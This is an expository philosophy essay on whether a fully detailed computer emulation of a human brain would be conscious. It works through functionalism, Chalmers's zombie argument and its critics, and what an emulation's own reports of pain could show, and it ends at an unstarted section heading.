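# Would a fully detailed computer simulation of a brain be conscious? Brain emulation and the philosophical zombie argument

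## The question and the terms it needs

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce both the brain's internal workings and the behaviour they cause. Nobody has built one of a human brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that it will probably take a few more decades. Suppose technicians scan a woman's brain, build the emulation and give it a simulated body. When someone pinches its simulated hand, it says "ow" and pulls the hand away, as she would have done. The question is whether it feels pain.

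The technicians could trace the pinch through the simulation, from the skin up the spinal cord, through the cortex and out to the muscles of the voice, and show that each step matched the corresponding step in her. Some philosophers think this would be enough to say that it hurt, because a state that does everything pain does is pain. Others would also ask what the machine is made of, since they think the material matters. Still others hold that no list of physical facts, about her or the machine, settles by itself whether anyone feels anything.

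### Experience, and what it might depend on

The dispute is about experience, or phenomenal consciousness. A state is an experience if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as there is when one is in pain or sees red. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term. Information is access-conscious when a system can use it to reason, report and act. The emulation plainly has something of that kind, since it can tell you which finger you pinched and may keep its hand away from you next time, but whether the pinch hurt remains open.

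Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of particular experiences, such as the sting of the pinch or how red looks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* points out, people who think that everything is physical can use the word too, and they take qualia to be physical.

Physicalism is the view that the physical facts determine all the facts, including those about experience. Saul Kripke imagined God creating the whole physical universe, down to the last particle, and asked whether God would have to do anything more for there to be consciousness. A physicalist has to answer no.

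Functionalism holds that what makes a state a particular mental state is its causal role, whatever material plays that role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares mental states to mousetraps, since anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap. On this view, pain is roughly the state that is caused by bodily damage and that causes a desire for it to stop, along with wincing and complaint. The desire matters as much to this role as the damage and the behaviour. Hilary Putnam, who did most to found modern functionalism, imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to show it. Someone who equates pain with pain behaviour has to say that super-Spartans feel none, whereas a functionalist can attribute pain to them because of their inner states.

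Computational functionalism is the narrower view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. One can accept functionalism and reject this view, and Chandaria and colleagues complain that writers often conflate the two. A biological functionalist might argue that pain's role includes acting on hormones and on the body's self-regulation, and that processing data cannot fill that role. Physicalism does not entail functionalism either. A physicalist who identifies pain with a certain kind of activity in brain tissue can consistently deny that the emulation feels anything.

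### What an emulation copies

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*. In their usage a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind them. They make this fairly exact. Let x(t) be the state of the original system at time t, I its input and O its output. The system then follows two rules:

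x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts in nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f under a one-to-one translation between the two systems' states. A simulation of the pinched woman only has to produce the right "ow", while an emulation must also produce it through internal states that correspond to hers.

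It may be that no brain can pass this test if it is applied strictly. Brains plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences at the start grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation then does something the woman might well have done, and she might not repeat her own behavior exactly either if she started again from the same state.

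*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail that an emulation might need, from high-level computational modules down to quantum interactions. The grouping below is coarser and adds bare behaviour at the top.

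| Level | What the model tracks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the person says and does in each situation | Everything inside the head |
| Brain regions | The activity of each area and its links to other areas | Individual neurons |
| Neurons | Each cell's firing and connections; in finer versions, ion channels and membrane voltages | Most of the cell's chemistry |
| Molecules | Concentrations of transmitters and proteins; in finer versions, the positions of single molecules | Motions of individual atoms |
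| Atoms | Every atom, and at the limit its quantum interactions | Nothing known to matter to a brain |

The hope is that an emulation can omit the finest levels of physical detail. That depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, where a system's large-scale behaviour is insensitive to the fine detail of its small-scale behaviour. Lasers have this property, so one can predict how the beam builds up without following each atom, but turbulent fluids do not. When Sandberg and Bostrom polled the experts at their 2007 workshop, most placed the level of detail needed for brains somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought that early emulations might need the states or distribution of protein complexes. This was an informal poll of a few invited enthusiasts and specialists, and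 Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary biological details as an unresolved question.

The poll was also about reproducing what a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom set a separate criterion of success for "mind emulation", in which the program has the same kind of experiences as the original. They note that it assumes multiple realizability (the idea that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials), but leave it unexamined.

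At every level in the table, the copy consists of numbers. Linssen and Koene, in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the state of a brain in terms of ion concentrations, phosphorylation patterns (which proteins carry a phosphate group) and receptor densities. In an emulation, each of these is an entry in memory, and running the emulation means repeatedly applying an update rule to the entries. Where one of the woman's neurons has minus 70 millivolts across its membrane, the computer has a pattern of bits that stands for minus 70. The chip holding those bits is not itself at minus 70 millivolts, and a chemist could not extract the simulated potassium from it. Each level down adds numbers that describe finer detail. So "every physical detail" means that each relevant physical quantity has a number that stands for it and changes as the quantity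 would have changed.

### Three kinds of duplicate

Arguments about zombies go wrong most easily when people mix up three beings, all of which say "ow" when pinched.

A physical duplicate of the woman is an atom-for-atom copy of her. A functional duplicate has parts that affect one another in the same pattern as hers do, but the parts may be made of silicon. A behavioural duplicate responds as she would in every situation, by whatever means. Given the same laws of nature, a physical duplicate is also a functional and a behavioural duplicate. The reverse does not hold, since a machine could match her behaviour with different internal workings, or match her workings in a different material.

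An emulation on an ordinary computer is certainly not her physical duplicate. At best it is a functional duplicate, and some philosophers and scientists deny it even that. (Sandberg and Bostrom do allow that an atom-for-atom copy would be an emulation of a sort, on a "somewhat inflexible and very particular kind of emulating computer".)

A zombie in the philosophers' sense is a physical duplicate of a conscious human that has no experience. Philosophers use zombies to argue against physicalism, and a merely behavioural or functional duplicate would not serve that purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, many physicalists already accept that such a duplicate might lack qualia. Here, "functional zombie" means a functional duplicate with no experience. If the emulation shares the woman's functional organization but feels nothing when pinched, it is a functional zombie and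 functionalism is false, though physicalism could still be true.

### Two senses of "possible"

Whether a zombie could exist depends on what "could" means. Something is naturally possible if the laws of nature of our world allow it. It is metaphysically possible if it could exist in the widest sense, even under other laws. For example, our laws don't allow a stone to drift upward on its own when you let go of it. But stones would do this if gravity repelled things instead of attracting them, so on the usual view the rising stone is metaphysically possible though naturally impossible. A four-sided triangle is impossible in both senses, because no change in the laws of nature could produce one.

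Few people, if any, think that zombies exist. Even a dualist, who thinks that experience is something over and above the physical, can hold that the laws of our world ensure that brains like ours come with experience. Zombies would then be naturally impossible, like the rising stone. A physicalist needs the stronger claim that zombies are impossible under any laws, like the four-sided triangle. David Chalmers's zombie argument is meant to refute this stronger claim.

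Any brain emulation that is built will run in our world, under our laws of nature. Whether it would be conscious is therefore a question about natural possibility, and one's view of physicalism does not settle the answer by itself. Chandaria and colleagues point out that a property dualist, who believes in one kind of substance with both physical and mental properties, can expect a machine to be conscious if the laws linking the two kinds of property attach experience to organization and the machine has the right organization.

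### What the optimistic view assumes

The optimistic view is that a good enough emulation would be conscious because it would run the right computation. Chandaria and colleagues identify three claims that computational functionalism depends on, and one can dispute any of them without disputing the others.

One is that the brain's relevant dynamics are computable in principle. The Church-Turing thesis doesn't establish this. It states that a Turing machine (an idealised computer that manipulates symbols by fixed rules) can compute any mathematical function that a person can work out by a systematic procedure, which leaves open whether what brains do is computable. People sometimes infer computability from the thesis alone, a mistake the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini calls the "Church-Turing fallacy". The argument needs a much stronger, physical version of the thesis, on which a Turing machine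 could simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy.

Roger Penrose dissents. He has argued that consciousness exploits non-computable physics connected with quantum gravity. Most people side instead with Max Tegmark, who estimated in 2000 that quantum coherence in the brain lasts between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Neural events take a thousandth to a tenth of a second, so on these figures the brain is effectively classical. Proponents of the quantum view dispute the calculation. Hava Siegelmann raised a separate worry, that analog networks whose connection strengths are real numbers of unlimited precision can in principle compute things that no Turing machine can. This seems a weak reason for doubt about actual brains, because they are too noisy for neurons to make use of such precision.

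Another claim is that the simulation could run on hardware that people could build. The computing resources needed to simulate a quantum system on a classical computer grow exponentially with the number of particles, so if brain function depended substantially on quantum coherence, an emulation might be possible in principle but infeasible in practice. If this claim is false, nobody will ever run an emulation, but that would not show that an emulation would feel nothing if it ran.

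The remaining claim is that the simulation preserves whatever functional organization mental states depend on. This claim matters most in the example, where the emulation is already running and has already said "ow". It also assumes that mental states depend on functional organization. Someone who thinks that pain requires living tissue could grant that the brain is computable, that the computer is fast enough and that the program preserves every causal role, and still deny that the emulation feels pain.

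### From machine tables to zombies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces functionalism back to Aristotle's account of the soul and Hobbes's picture of the mind as a "calculating machine". The modern version dates from papers that Putnam published in 1960 and 1967. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes its simplest form, in which a mental state is a state of a Turing machine, defined by a machine table. For each state and input, the table gives an output and the next state. For example, if the machine is in state 4 and receives a pinch, it says "ow" and goes to state 7. The table doesn't specify what state 4 is physically made of, so an octopus with a very different nervous system could be in pain, and so could a computer. Closer to Truth's *Putnam's Machine Functionalism* quotes Putnam's remark that "we could be made of Swiss cheese".

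The zombie idea has older precursors. Descartes came close to it, but he thought a mindless perfect imitation of a human being was impossible because no machine could use language creatively or cope with arbitrary situations as people do. By the later nineteenth century physiologists were beginning to explain human movement in purely physical terms, and T. H. Huxley concluded that we are "conscious automata", whose experiences are by-products with no effect on what our bodies do. In 1931 G. F. Stout pointed out that if Huxley were right, human bodies would have built the same bridges and had the same arguments about materialism even if nobody had ever experienced anything. Stout thought common sense would find this incredible.

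In 1970, Keith Campbell described an "imitation man", who has brain states like ours but does not experience pain or colour, as a counterexample to the theory that mental states are brain states. Robert Kirk introduced the word "zombie" in 1974 and used the idea to argue against physicalism in general. Sepetyi (2021) also credits Kirk with the concept, though Stout and Campbell already had most of it. The name comes from Caribbean folklore, where zombies are corpses that magicians make walk and work. It is slightly unfortunate, as Kirk suggests in *Zapping the Zombies*, because anyone could tell that those creatures were not conscious, whereas the philosophers' zombie outwardly seems like an ordinary person. Kirk later changed his mind and argued that zombies are not really conceivable.

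People have since applied several kinds of evidence to simulated brains. Chalmers and his critics argue from what one can coherently conceive. Others ask what would cause an emulation's reports of pain. Some thought experiments describe machines that seem to have the right organization but no mind. In others, a person's neurons are replaced with artificial ones, one at a time, to see where experience could disappear. More technical work analyses what it means to run a program, and includes some formal results on when a physical system counts as computing and on whether a digital computer shares the brain's causal structure. Neuroscientists have contributed laboratory findings and partial simulations, and surveys record what philosophers, scientists and the public believe.

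## The zombie argument and what it implies for simulated brains

The zombie argument starts from what people can coherently conceive and ends with a conclusion about what the world contains. David Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, sets it out with two letters. P is the conjunction of all the microphysical truths about the universe. Q is any truth about experience, such as the truth that the woman with the pinched hand feels pain. "P and not Q" then describes a universe with exactly our physics, in which she pulls her hand away and says "ow" but nothing hurts. The argument runs:

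1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If "P and not Q" is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a physicalist has to reject one of them. Hardly anyone rejects the third. If the physical facts fix all the facts, there can't be a universe with the same physical facts and less experience. (Extra experience would be harmless. A physicalist can allow that some other universe has our physics plus a few immaterial spirits, which is why Q has to be a truth about experience being present.)

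The argument can rest on a case much less extreme than a whole universe of zombies. It would be enough to conceive of one person whose experience differs for a moment from her physical duplicate's. For example, she might see a slightly different shade at one point in the background. Chalmers uses such cases to answer objections that depend on how strange zombies are.

### What "conceivable" has to mean

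If "conceivable" is defined too loosely, the second premise is plainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can fully grasp what a circle and a rational number are without knowing that the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is irrational. In a loose sense, that person can conceive of the ratio being rational, even though that is impossible.

Chalmers therefore uses a stricter standard, on which a claim is ideally conceivable if even a perfect reasoner could not rule it out a priori, that is, by thought alone. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, illustrates the difference. Nobody has proved or refuted it, so we may seem able to conceive of it being true and also of it being false, but only because our reasoning is limited. There is no reason to think that both possibilities would remain open to a perfect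 reasoner.

He also distinguishes negative from positive conceivability. A claim is negatively conceivable if nobody can rule it out a priori. It is positively conceivable if someone can imagine a situation in which it is true and keep adding details without reaching a contradiction. He thinks zombies are conceivable in both senses.

Andrew Bailey has objected that ordinary people can't know what an ideal reasoner would find, which would make the argument useless. Chalmers replies that we already know some of this. For example, we know that an ideal reasoner would rule out 0 = 1 and would not rule out that someone exists.

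He has an argument for putting zombies on the second list, beyond a feeling that they make sense. Physics describes what parts there are, how they are arranged and how they change. From such a description one can deduce more facts about arrangement and change, including that the woman's hand moves and her mouth makes the sound "ow". Deducing that it hurts would require a link in meaning between those facts and the feeling. The only candidate he finds even remotely tenable is that "pain" means a state with a certain causal role, and he thinks the word doesn't mean that.

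Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary supports the same point. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she does learn this, she could not have worked it out from the physical facts.

### Water, and why pain might be different

The second premise seems to have a simple counterexample. Since Kripke, most philosophers have accepted that water is necessarily H₂O, so nothing made of other molecules would be water. But people had to discover by experiment that water is H₂O, because nobody could have ruled out the alternatives by thought alone. So "water is not H₂O" seems conceivable, yet it is impossible. Perhaps pain without its brain state is impossible in the same way, and we can conceive of it only because thought alone can't show us that the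 two are identical.

Chalmers answers with two-dimensional semantics, a theory on which a sentence can be true or false of a possible world in two ways. Consider a world where the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes is a different compound, XYZ. If that turns out to be our own world, then the chemists made a mistake and water is not H₂O. But if the chemists were right, the XYZ world is only a way things might have gone. Our word "water" then refers to the stuff in our lakes, which is H₂O, and the XYZ world merely contains something that resembles water. So "Water is not H₂O" is true of the XYZ world in the first way and false of it in the second. Chalmers calls the rule that gives the first truth value the sentence's primary intension, and the rule that gives the second its secondary intension.

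| Sentence and world | If that world turns out to be ours | As an alternative to our world |
|---|---|---|
| "Water is not H₂O", at the XYZ world | True | False |
| "Nobody feels pain", at the zombie world | True | True |

When people conceive of water not being H₂O, then, they are imagining a possible world. Their only mistake is to describe it as a world where water is something else. Chalmers thinks all of Kripke's examples work like this, so he replaces the second premise with a more careful one, which says that whatever is ideally conceivable is true of some possible world when we treat that world as a hypothesis about what our own is like.

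That is weaker than what he needs, because physicalism concerns the right-hand column of the table. A physicalist could accept that the world we imagine when we imagine zombies is possible, but say we have misdescribed it.

For that to work, pain would need the same gap between appearance and reality that water has. A liquid can look and taste like water without being water, but, as Kripke observed, whatever feels like pain is pain. And a world in which nothing feels like pain contains no pain, however one considers it. This is why both entries in the table's second row are "true".

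The argument might still have a gap in its treatment of physics. "Mass" plausibly refers to whatever property makes things resist acceleration and attract one another. Another world could have a different property in that role, which Chalmers calls "schmass". That world would have the same physical structure as ours but different underlying properties, so it would not be a true physical duplicate. If the zombie world is like this, physicalism could still be true, but only if the hidden nature of our matter determines whether we are conscious. This view is called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, who held that physics reveals how matter behaves but not what it is in itself. Chalmers accepts that his argument can't exclude this view, so he concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true. He adds that many physicalists would not welcome the second option.

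Philip Goff has tried to answer this objection by replacing zombies with ghosts, which are subjects of experience with no physical nature at all. If ghosts are possible, he argues, then experience is not physical, whatever the intrinsic nature of matter is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicalists will probably raise their objections to zombies against ghosts too.

### Whether zombies make sense

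Daniel Dennett thinks that people who claim to imagine zombies have not imagined them thoroughly enough. The woman's zombie twin notices the pinch, winces at the thought of another, remembers the first one an hour later and judges it worse than a paper cut. Her brain does all this just as the woman's does. In Dennett's view, consciousness is a huge complex of capacities like these, not something extra that one could subtract while leaving them in place. He says that people who think they have subtracted it have imagined a being that violates their own definition of a zombie.

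Chalmers would agree that zombies are incoherent if being conscious simply meant having such capacities, but he denies that it does. Assuming functionalism would beg the question, but any independent argument for functionalism is also an argument against zombies. Dennett's objection is therefore about as strong as the case for his own theory of consciousness. It does show that "I can picture it" is poor evidence, because someone who has pictured a person with a blank stare has not pictured a zombie.

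Robert Kirk, who once argued that zombies are possible, now tries to derive a contradiction from the idea of them without assuming functionalism. Suppose we add nonphysical qualia to a zombie world so that its inhabitants become conscious. Every physical event in that world already has a physical cause, so the added qualia have no effect on anything. If zombies are conceivable, it seems that people with inert qualia are conceivable too, but Kirk thinks the description of this second world is incoherent. Sepetyi's *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide* presents one version of the argument as this transformation from the first world to the second.

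According to Kirk, the problem arises when people in the second world think about their experiences. Suppose the woman compares today's pinch with yesterday's. Comparing is a causal process, and inert qualia can't take part in it, so her brain must do the comparing. But her brain is connected to her pain only by producing it and by having a matching structure, and Kirk argues that this isn't enough to put her in touch with her own pain. If he is right, the story contradicts itself, because it describes her as conscious, and conscious people are in touch with their pains.

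According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers replies that we are "acquainted" with our experiences. On his account, having the pain is enough to make the thought a thought about pain and to justify it, even if the pain did not cause the thought. Acquaintance is a rather obscure relation, and anyone who believes that our qualia are inert should worry about Kirk's problem. But Kirk set out to find a contradiction, and the obscurity of the relation does not seem to amount to one.

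Chalmers also denies that zombies commit anyone to inert qualia in our world. A dualist who thinks that minds push matter around can conceive of a physically identical zombie world as one with large causal gaps, or with something else filling them. And many physicalists think that pain causes wincing and still find zombies conceivable. (Nigel Thomas objects instead to what zombies say about themselves, a problem for the next section.)

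David Braddon-Mitchell offers a more indirect argument against the first premise. If an oracle told us that the world is purely physical, we would conclude that pain was physical after all, not that nobody had ever been in pain. This suggests that our concept of experience refers to a special nonphysical property if there is one, and otherwise to a physical property. We can't rule out such a nonphysical property by thought alone, so it is conceivable that zombies are possible. But it would be a conceptual truth that a purely physical duplicate of our world contains experience, which makes zombies themselves inconceivable.

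Chalmers accepts that we would react to the oracle in this way but, following Torin Alter, explains the reaction differently. On their account, we are more certain that we are conscious than we are of any philosophical theory. That certainty comes from having experiences, which a zombie world lacks, and not from analysing the concept of experience.

### Conceivable but impossible

Many physicalists concede that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They think pain is identical to some physical state in every possible world, and that reasoning alone can't reveal this identity. They therefore don't have to claim that pain and neurons are connected in meaning. But they still have to explain why we can conceive of zombies if zombies are impossible, and the explanation of why we can conceive of water without H2O doesn't seem to work for pain.

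Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin look for a psychological explanation of why a pain seems separable from its brain state. We think about pain by having it or imagining it, and about neurons by applying a theory. Because these abilities can operate independently, the pain and the brain state would seem separable to us even if they were the same thing.

Chalmers thinks this is at best half of an explanation. Separate processes also let us combine colours with shapes, and nobody infers that red squares are impossible. He also gives the example of five-horned animals, which are presumably possible whether or not anyone has seen one, so his point doesn't depend on our having seen red squares. Hill and McLaughlin explain why zombies are conceivable, but he thinks they still need to explain how something so conceivable could be impossible. They could fairly reply that they don't have to prove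 zombies impossible. If we would find zombies conceivable whether or not they were possible, finding them conceivable is not much evidence that they are possible.

Stephen Yablo argues against the general link between conceivability and possibility. It seems conceivable that a necessarily existing god exists, and it also seems conceivable that no such god exists. But a necessary being exists in every possible world if it exists in any, so these can't both be possible, and at least one thing that seems conceivable is impossible. Chalmers responds that a necessarily existing god is not ideally conceivable. To conceive of one, he says, we would have to conceive that a godless world is impossible even though it is conceivable, which amounts to conceiving that his principle, that whatever is ideally conceivable is possible, is false. This looks like using the principle to defend itself. He concedes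 that such cases and undecided questions in higher set theory are perhaps the most serious challenges to it.

Chalmers also has a positive argument for the principle. Scientists who wonder whether the laws of nature might be different need to reason about worlds with other laws, and we can reason about zombie worlds in the same way. So we already need a space of coherently describable worlds. Physicalists who call zombies conceivable but impossible have to add a second, smaller space of worlds that are "really" possible. Chalmers thinks this second space explains nothing. He asks why there shouldn't be just one possible world, or 37, if possibility has no connection with what we can coherently conceive.

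The reply he considers most attractive is the phenomenal concept strategy, which locates the gap between brain and experience in the concepts we use to think about what our experiences are like. Brian Loar compared these to your concept of a kind of cactus that you can recognize on sight but can't name. You could also have a botanist's theoretical concept of that cactus without realizing that both concepts refer to the same plant. David Papineau suggested in 2002 that we think about an experience with a term of the form "the experience: —", where an actual or imagined experience fills the blank. If so, thinking about pain involves a pain or something like one, whereas thinking about neurons does not. Thoughts about neurons would then seem to leave the pain out even if the pain was neural activity. Papineau thinks this also explains why dualism appeals to people who have never heard an argument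 for it.

*The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, a defence of this approach, concludes that people will always be able to think the feeling might have been absent, however much physical information they have. This is a fact about human thought, and it is consistent with the feeling being physical.

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) argues that no version of the strategy can work. A physicalist needs a special feature of our concepts, K, to explain why experience puzzles us, and also needs physics to explain K. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a human being that lacks K. If we can, then physics does not fully explain why we have K, which leaves an explanatory gap for K like the original one for consciousness. If we can't, then zombies have K too. But zombies, he says, are not in our position with respect to consciousness, so K can't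 explain that position.

To support the last step, he imagines Zombie Mary leaving her black-and-white room. She gains the ability to sort red things from green ones, and she can think "I am in this state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she makes no discovery like Mary's.

Katalin Balog would dispute this. She suggests that when a zombie uses the words "phenomenal consciousness", they refer to one of its brain states, so what it says is true. Zombie Mary could then make a discovery that corresponds to Mary's. Chalmers, however, asks us to imagine two zombies arguing over whether phenomenal consciousness exists, and thinks it plausible that the one who denies it is right. Luis Alejandro Murillo-Lara objects that zombies can't share our position because they lack a kind of mental state that we have, not for the reason Chalmers gives. If sharing our position requires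 having all of our psychological attributes, zombies can't be used to test K.

Chalmers's dilemma seems unlikely to convert many physicalists, though it requires them to say more about what zombies would know. A physicalist thinks that Mary's discovery is a physical event in her brain, and so will naturally say that her physical duplicate makes the same discovery, or that the duplicate was never a zombie.

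### Arguments that run the other way

Some critics use Chalmers's method to argue for the opposite conclusion. *The anti-zombie argument* (Frankish, 2007) defines an anti-zombie as a being that has all our physical properties and no others, but has the same experiences as we do, so its experiences are purely physical. Anti-zombies seem as easy to conceive as zombies. If whatever is conceivable is possible, then anti-zombies are possible, and the physics of their world is enough for experience. Our world has the same physics, so our physics is also enough for experience, and physicalism is true.

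The zombie and anti-zombie arguments can't both be sound. Only one possible world has our physics and nothing more, and its inhabitants are either conscious or not. Anyone who uses the zombie argument must therefore show that anti-zombies are incoherent.

Frankish thinks this leaves the zombie argument either unsound or redundant. Its defender can't rule out anti-zombies by citing the conceivability of zombies, since a physicalist can equally cite the conceivability of anti-zombies to rule out zombies. But if the defender has independent proof that experience is not physical, the zombie argument is unnecessary.

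Replying to an earlier argument of this kind, Chalmers remarked that many people find it very hard to imagine consciousness being a physical process. Frankish answers that this difficulty is irrelevant. He says it is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were different people, but their being the same person is no less conceivable in the relevant sense.

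Cutter, in *The Inconceivability Argument*, makes the stronger claim that one can't positively conceive of someone having a vivid experience of pink wholly in virtue of the movements of colourless, insentient atoms. Sepetyi, in *Why phenomenal zombies are conceivable*, also argues that zombies pass the test and anti-zombies fail it. If Cutter is right, the symmetry fails, which favours the dualist. But he presents his claim as a separate argument against physicalism, with an advantage over the conceivability argument. That rather supports Frankish's charge of redundancy.

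Richard Brown imagines two other creatures. A shombie, which is much like an anti-zombie, is a physical duplicate of him that is conscious and entirely physical. A zoombie duplicates him in every nonphysical respect but has no experience. If zoombies are possible, the nonphysical facts do not guarantee experience, and dualism faces the same problem that zombies pose for physicalism. In *The Conceivability of Shombies*, Brown is willing to grant that whatever is conceivable is possible, but he still thinks the zombie argument is inconclusive. Douglas Campbell, Jack Copeland and Zhuo-Ran Deng argued in 2017 that every conceivability argument has a mirror image, which one can reject only by undermining the original, and they call all such arguments "logically bankrupt".

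These parallel arguments weaken the zombie argument more than attempts to find a contradiction in zombies do, because the physicalist has to show much less. Anti-zombies only need to seem about as coherent as zombies. To many people they do, and in that case what we can conceive doesn't favour either side.

### Putting a computer in place of the brain

None of this yet concerns an emulation. To adapt the argument, let C stand for all the facts about a running emulation of the woman: what its memory holds at each moment, the rule that updates the memory, what the program would have done if nobody had pinched it, and what hardware carries it out. Let Q now be the claim that the emulation feels pain. The argument becomes:

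1. "C and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "C and not Q" is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If "C and not Q" is metaphysically possible, feeling pain is not the same thing as running that program.
4. So feeling pain is not the same thing as running that program.

The third premise holds because if pain were identical to a certain computation, nothing could perform that computation without being in pain, just as there can't be H₂O without water.

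The first premise is easier to accept here than in the original argument, because it requires conceiving of a computer without experience rather than a living brain without it. Chalmers observes that most physicalists who find zombies conceivable also treat it as an open question whether a duplicate with silicon chips in place of neurons would be conscious in our world. The second premise is unchanged and faces the same objections.

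One could also reach this conclusion without mentioning computers. The neurons of the woman's zombie twin match hers and fire in the same pattern, so the two brains perform the same computation. If zombies are possible, that computation can take place without experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The 2D Argument Against Materialism* describes Chalmers's target as any view that identifies experience with a physical or functional property of the brain.

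Russellian monism doesn't support identifying consciousness with computation either. If experience depends on the hidden nature of matter, it depends on something a program doesn't specify, since the same program can run on different materials. A Russellian monist may or may not expect silicon to have the right hidden nature.

If the argument is sound, C does not guarantee Q in every possible world. But a law of nature might still make C guarantee Q in our world, just as one makes a released stone fall here. The original argument also allows for laws that link P to Q.

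Chalmers believes that laws of nature link physical systems to consciousness. He thinks these laws probably rule out zombies, and also unconscious beings that share only our functional organization. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he considered a person whose experience of part of the visual field switches between red and blue while everything keeps the same functional role. He argued that this is logically possible but naturally impossible, based on thought experiments about gradually changing a working brain, such as by replacing its neurons. If he is right about the laws, and if an emulation really has the brain's fine-grained organization, then the emulation is conscious and physicalism is false.

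A different dualist could believe in laws that link experience to living cells or to certain molecules, in which case the emulation would feel nothing. Both dualists can accept every step of the zombie argument, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of laws to the other.

The mirror arguments also apply to computers. If we can conceive of an emulation that is conscious solely because of what it computes, without special laws or special matter, and the second premise is true, then it is possible for the computation alone to be enough for consciousness. If it is enough in one possible world, in the sense that experience is nothing over and above the computation, then it is enough in all of them. A defender of the argument from C has to explain why the idea of such an emulation is incoherent when "C and not Q" is not.

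### Rejecting zombies and still doubting the emulation

Someone who thinks that zombies are impossible doesn't have to say that the emulation is conscious, because the emulation is not her physical duplicate. A physicalist can consistently say that P guarantees pain but C does not.

Whether rejecting zombies implies that an emulation would be conscious depends on the reason for rejecting them. Dennett and Kirk reject zombies because they think experience consists in functions that a zombie would share. They should therefore expect a sufficiently faithful emulation to be conscious, since it would share those functions too. Hill and McLaughlin reject zombies because they identify sensations with physical states, which we know only as states of brains. Whether a computer could be in the same states depends on which states they are, and it could not if they are states of living tissue.

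| | The emulation is conscious | The emulation is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalist | Dennett and Kirk, by implication, since both are functionalists | No firm holder among the philosophers above; open to identity theorists such as Hill and McLaughlin |
| Not a physicalist | Chalmers, provided that the emulation has the brain's fine-grained organization | Descartes, by implication, since a machine has no immaterial mind |

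Two of these entries are inferred from more general views. Frankish lists both Dennett and Kirk among the physicalists who deny that zombies are conceivable, and the rest of the inference comes from functionalism. But when Dennett and Kirk argue against zombies, they write about duplicates of human beings, not programs. Descartes never considered an emulation either, and he would have expected the machine to fail as a copy of the woman as soon as anyone tried to talk with it.

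## What a simulated brain's own reports could show

The emulation of the woman with the pinched hand can talk, so the technicians could ask it whether the pinch hurt and whether it is conscious. It will say yes to both questions.

Functionalists and people who think only living tissue can feel would both expect the emulation to say it is in pain. Functionalists expect this because they think the emulation is in pain, and people in pain tend to say so. The others expect it because the emulation reproduces every step from the original person's skin to her voice, and she would have said the same thing. If the emulation denied having experiences, the most likely explanation would be a copying error.

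Bayes' rule shows how much the report should change anyone's mind. Let C be the claim that the emulation is conscious, and let R be its report that it is:

P(C | R) = P(R | C) P(C) / [P(R | C) P(C) + P(R | not C) P(not C)]

If you start out 50% confident that an accurate emulation is conscious, and it is certain to give the report whether or not it is conscious, your confidence after the report should be (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5), which is still 50%. If you start at 10%, you stay at 10%. A longer or more moving report doesn't help, because it is also equally likely either way.

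This assumes you already know the emulation is accurate. If you don't, the report is some evidence that the copying worked. Say the copying has a 50% chance of having worked, and a working copy has a 50% chance of being conscious. A working copy always gives the report, whether or not it is conscious. A failed copy is never conscious and gives the report one time in ten. Before the copy speaks, the chance that it is conscious is 25%. Afterwards, the chance that the copying worked is about 91%, so the chance that the copy is conscious is about 45%. Further conversation can't raise that above 50%, your original estimate for a working copy.

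Some dualists would make a different prediction. The physicist Avshalom Elitzur, whom Chalmers discusses in *The Conscious Mind*, argued in 1989 that our talk about consciousness shows the laws of physics to be incomplete, because a nonphysical mind must be helping to produce that talk. On that view, a program that applies only the known laws to a model brain should fail to reproduce the person's behavior at some point, most likely when the conversation turns to experience. An emulation that discussed its pains just as the woman does would be evidence against Elitzur's view, but it wouldn't show that the pinch hurt.

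### Systems that nobody copied from a speaker

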